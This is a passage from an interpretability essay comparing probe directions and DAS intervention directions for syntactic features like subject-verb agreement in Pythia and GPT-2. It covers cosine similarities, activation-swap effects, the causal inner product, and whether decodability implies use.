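### The same layers and tokens

Arora and colleagues swapped activations along both the DAS and probe directions at every layer and region of pythia-1b, using the negative polarity and filler-gap sentences that they also followed through training. Swapping along the DAS direction had the larger effect throughout, but the regions that mattered most in each layer were largely the same for both directions. They show this overlap in heat maps but do not measure it.

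The heat maps show where swapping along the probe direction changes the output. These locations can differ from those where the probe is accurate, as they did for nouns in BERT's last layers.

Some agreement is also unavoidable, because in the proportional approximation a swap has no effect where either the activation difference *d* or the log-odds gradient *u* is zero. Before the word that differs between the sentences, *d* is zero, so every direction scores 0. At a token that no later layer uses, *u* is zero. The two kinds of direction could still have disagreed, because DAS can score well where *d* and *u* are perpendicular and a full swap does nothing. In these two tasks, however, DAS mostly had its largest effects at tokens where a direction trained without the model's output also worked.

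### The same vector

None of the syntax studies discussed so far seems to report the cosine between a probe direction and a DAS direction. Arora and colleagues trained both kinds of direction for all 29 tasks but compared only their effects.

The closest figures concern sentiment rather than syntax. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used templated movie reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and computed directions from the adjectives' activations in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The probe and mean-difference directions had a cosine of 0.99 with each other, and the DAS direction had a cosine of 0.87 with each of them. A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of the others. They conclude that the methods all approximate one direction, with some noise.

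The DAS direction also predicted sentiment about as well as the probe. Tigges and colleagues used each direction to label words of web text with extreme values along it as positive or negative. The labels were correct 86% of the time for DAS, 89% for the probe and 80% for the mean difference.

The two directions differed more in their effects. In pythia-1.4b, swapping along the DAS direction reversed the model's preference in all the template reviews, compared with 86% for the probe direction. On phrases from real reviews, swapping reversed it 53.5% of the time with the DAS direction and 16.8% with the probe direction.

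A cosine of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, and the proportional approximation shows why it is compatible with such a gap. The best direction for a swap bisects the angle θ between *d* and *u*, and the mean difference lies along the average *d*. The cosine between them is therefore

√((1 + cos θ) / 2)

Even when *d* and *u* are perpendicular, this is 0.71, so a DAS direction whose entire effect comes from a dormant component would still look fairly similar to the mean difference.

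A cosine of 0.87 between the DAS direction and the mean difference implies that cos θ is about 0.51 and that DAS should have 1.5 times the effect of the mean difference. In the template reviews, DAS shifted the model's preference by 109.8% and the mean difference by 73.9%, also a ratio of 1.5. The match may be a coincidence, because the cosine comes from GPT-2 small and the effects come from pythia-1.4b. For filler-gap sentences in pythia-6.9b, where DAS scored 9.3 and the full swap 3.6, the same reasoning predicts a cosine of about 0.79.

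The cosine between a DAS direction and a probe direction also depends on which probe the researcher trains. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with different regularization penalties, and all of them had training accuracies between 98% and 100%. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 30 most important features in each probe. The probe with the strongest penalty and the one without a penalty shared only about four of them.

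### What the recent dissociation studies found

Because of this instability, Tiwari and colleagues used a different truth direction for their main experiment, one that didn't require choosing a penalty. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature, measured by a gradient. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance.

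The researchers next removed features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. The results do not support the conclusion that only 12% of what the probe reads affects the answer.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the probe and by how strongly they activate | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
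| Top 16 by alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features with the largest gradients were no better at changing answers than the features most aligned with the probe. Removing a feature matters only if the feature is active and the output responds to it, and neither ranking accounts for activity. The whole probe direction did affect the answers. The study shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of its direction matter, but it does not establish how close that direction is to one DAS would find. It tested only one layer of one model, on truthfulness.

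Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a sharper split between directions that predict an outcome and directions that change it. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it combines some of six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack when a path fails. By the end of the model's working, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers compared the probe directions with mean differences and with vectors optimised to make a correct answer more likely when added to the activations. In the residual stream and the feed-forward parts, the optimised vectors were about as far from the probe directions and mean differences as random directions would be. Agreement was closer only in some attention heads.

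None of the three methods reliably improved the answers. In one comparison on 256 problems, adding the mean difference corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three. Adding the probe direction at all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven.

This warning about decodability transfers poorly to syntax. The optimised vector is the same for every problem, whereas DAS takes a new value from each source sentence. Grammatical number also determines the form of the verb, but a signal that the working has gone wrong doesn't determine which numbers to combine next.

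The nearest evidence on syntax comes from comparing probe directions with gradients. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 features in pythia-410m and pythia-1b. Four were syntactic, including part of speech and the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. They measured the share of the next-word loss gradient that lay in the subspace defined by each probe's weights, and compared it with the share for a probe trained on random labels.

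From step 64 of training, the real probe captured the larger share in 90% of combinations of feature, layer and training step in pythia-1b and 87% in pythia-410m. For part of speech, it did so in every combination. DAS learns from similar gradients, so syntactic probe directions appear to have something in common with the directions DAS would favour. The link is loose because the loss covers every next word in ordinary text rather than a contrast such as "is" against "are". Wang and colleagues warn against citing their measure as evidence that a model uses a concept.

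### Measuring a feature and changing it

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a reason to expect two directions for one feature. They define one kind of linear representation in the space of output-word vectors and another in the space of context vectors, and prove that the first corresponds to probing and the second to intervening.

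In the last step of its computation, a language model gives each possible next word *y* after a text *x* a probability proportional to e^(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)), where λ(*x*) is the final activation and γ(*y*) is a fixed vector that the model stores for *y* (*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, 2026). The log odds of "are" over "is" are therefore λ(*x*)·(γ(are) − γ(is)).

Suppose these vectors had only two coordinates.

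| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Present | is (0, 0) | are (1, 0) |
| Past | was (1, 1) | were (2, 1) |

The plural form differs from the singular by (1, 0) in both tenses, and the past form differs from the present by (1, 1) for both singular and plural. To measure number, a researcher takes the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), which gives the log odds of "are" over "is".

Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of "are" over "is" by 1, but it also raises those of "was" over "is" by 1. To change number without changing tense, the researcher can instead add (1, −1), which has the same effect on number. The direction that measures number, (1, 0), and the direction that changes only number, (1, −1), have a cosine of 0.71, although the model has a single linear feature for number.

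Number and tense are causally separable, meaning that either can change without the other. On their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park, Choe and Veitch define the causal inner product as one that makes the difference vectors of every such pair of concepts perpendicular. The inner product of two word vectors γ and γ′ is then γᵀ*M*γ′, where *M* is a matrix. If it is zero for the number and tense vectors, adding *M* times the number vector to the activation cannot affect tense. Multiplying by *M* therefore turns the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it. In the example, *M* has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and *M*(1, 0) is (1, −1).

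We can learn little about the model at this last step from the ordinary cosine between the two directions. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every activation would leave the predictions unchanged but lower the cosine from 0.71 to 0.45.

DAS would ideally learn the direction that bisects the angle between the changing direction and the measuring direction. If the base is singular, the source is plural and the tense is the same, the changing direction is the natural difference *d*, (1, −1), the measuring direction is the gradient *u*, (1, 0), and the DAS direction is about (0.92, −0.38). Swapping along the DAS direction raises the log odds of "are" over "is" by 1.21, compared with 1 for the full swap, but it also raises the log odds of "was" over "is" by 0.71. If we stretched the coordinates so that *M* became the identity matrix, all three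 directions would coincide and DAS would lose its advantage over the full swap. Some of the extra effect of DAS at the final layer could therefore come from the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations.

This account fits verb number at the last token of the last layer, because "is" and "are" differ in the same property as "has" and "have" or "was" and "were". It fits other syntactic cases less well. "Him" and a period do not differ in a property that many pairs of words share, so a filler-gap dependency has no obvious difference vector in the vocabulary. Most of the syntactic experiments also take place in the middle layers, where the activation passes through later layers before it affects word probabilities. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) develop a method that uses probes to change a concept with the least possible effect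 on others, but they too consider only activations that directly define word probabilities.

Part of the idea carries over to the middle layers. The swap formula uses *a* twice, once to read the difference between source and base and once to write the change. The two jobs can have separate vectors, *w* for reading and *v* for writing, scaled so that *w*·*v* = 1:

*b* + ((*s* − *b*)·*w*) *v*

In the earlier example with a quiet coordinate, swapping along the LDA direction moved the coordinate that mattered by only 0.04. If we read with the LDA weights and write with their pattern, which is the mean difference, the same pair of sentences moves it by the full 2. The covariance of the activations plays the role of *M* here, since it turns a filter into its pattern. But the covariance describes how activations vary, not which concepts can change independently, so it need not equal *M*.

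Whether the cosine between two directions in a middle layer is meaningful depends on which representations count as equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ on this point. The cosine is arbitrary if activations stretched along some directions count as equivalent to the originals, but not if only rotated ones do, because rotation preserves it. Rotation is the better choice for the residual stream because most transformers rescale an activation by its size before each layer uses it, and stretching would alter that step.

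The evidence for the causal inner product also warrants caution. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published on a forum, finds that the perpendicular directions reported in this work and in a related paper on categories and hierarchies occur almost everywhere, "even at places they should not". Vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular by chance, so perpendicularity alone is weak evidence.

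### When a direction passes one test and fails the other

Philosophers commonly hold that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the rest of the system uses that information. Many add that the state must be able to misrepresent, as when a thermometer shows the wrong temperature. In language models, probing tests whether a state carries the information, and intervention tests whether the rest of the model uses it.

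Suppose a probe direction predicts subject number almost perfectly, but swapping activations along it doesn't affect the verb. Researchers who rely on probes will say that the activation contains number and that the model may use it for something else, such as choosing a pronoun later. Researchers who rely on interventions will say that the model does not represent number there in a way that helps explain its verbs. Wang and colleagues report an intermediate case in pythia-410m, where the decodability of number rose most steeply around training step 300 and accuracy on agreement around step 1,400. The information was apparently available well before the model used it reliably.

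Both sides can be wrong if they conclude that a model doesn't use a feature because changing one direction has no effect. For example, LDA's direction scored near zero on agreement across a prepositional phrase, but other directions changed the verb, so the model was using the feature and LDA's direction was a poor way to change it. To show that a feature is unused at a given layer and token, researchers would at least have to find that the mean difference and the full swap fail there too.

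Conversely, a direction can change the verb but predict number poorly. Supporters of DAS can answer that poor accuracy doesn't count against such a direction. In the example with the quiet coordinate, the mean difference was the weaker classifier but worked far better for interventions. Noise that varies from sentence to sentence makes a classifier less accurate, but it cancels within a minimal pair if both sentences share it.

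A direction with a consistent effect must also carry some information. Its score is (*d*·*a*)(*u*·*a*), which is zero unless the source and base differ along it. If *u* stays about the same across sentences, the plural sentence must usually fall on the same side of its singular partner. An effective direction can therefore be a poor predictor of number across unrelated sentences, but it can't be a poor one within pairs.

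A better objection from supporters of probing is that a direction may carry information in one component and affect the model's output through another. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's feed-forward layers would pass both tests, although much of the difference between the sentences lay in its disconnected component and the model's response to the intervention came from its dormant one. The requirement must therefore be that the model uses the same information that the direction carries, not just that the direction carries information and affects the output.

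In the proportional approximation, the full swap measures this. It had almost no effect in that feed-forward part, so the claim that the model represents the feature fails there. It had a clear effect on agreement in pythia-6.9b, so the claim holds there whichever direction a researcher prefers. The two directions can differ without any disagreement about whether the model represents number, because the question of which vector to call "the plural direction" arises only after the full swap has shown an effect.

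Even if a probe and DAS found the same direction, that would not settle what the model represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains the linear structure of activations by the statistics of the answers a model might give. On this account, a direction behaves like a concept when those statistics match the researcher's labels. In subject-verb agreement, for example, a direction at the last token might encode that the next word is a plural verb, rather than that the subject is plural. The probe would still predict the subject's number and DAS would still change the verb, so neither result would distinguish the two possibilities.

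A representation must be capable of being wrong, so a model's agreement errors may help distinguish a direction that represents the subject's number from one that follows the verb the model is about to produce. Sometimes a model continues "The author near the senators" with "are". If the value along the direction at "senators" is then on the singular side, the direction follows the subject, and the error arises later. If it is on the plural side, the direction either follows the upcoming verb or misrepresents the subject. The value at "author" cannot depend on "senators", because the model computes it before reaching that word.
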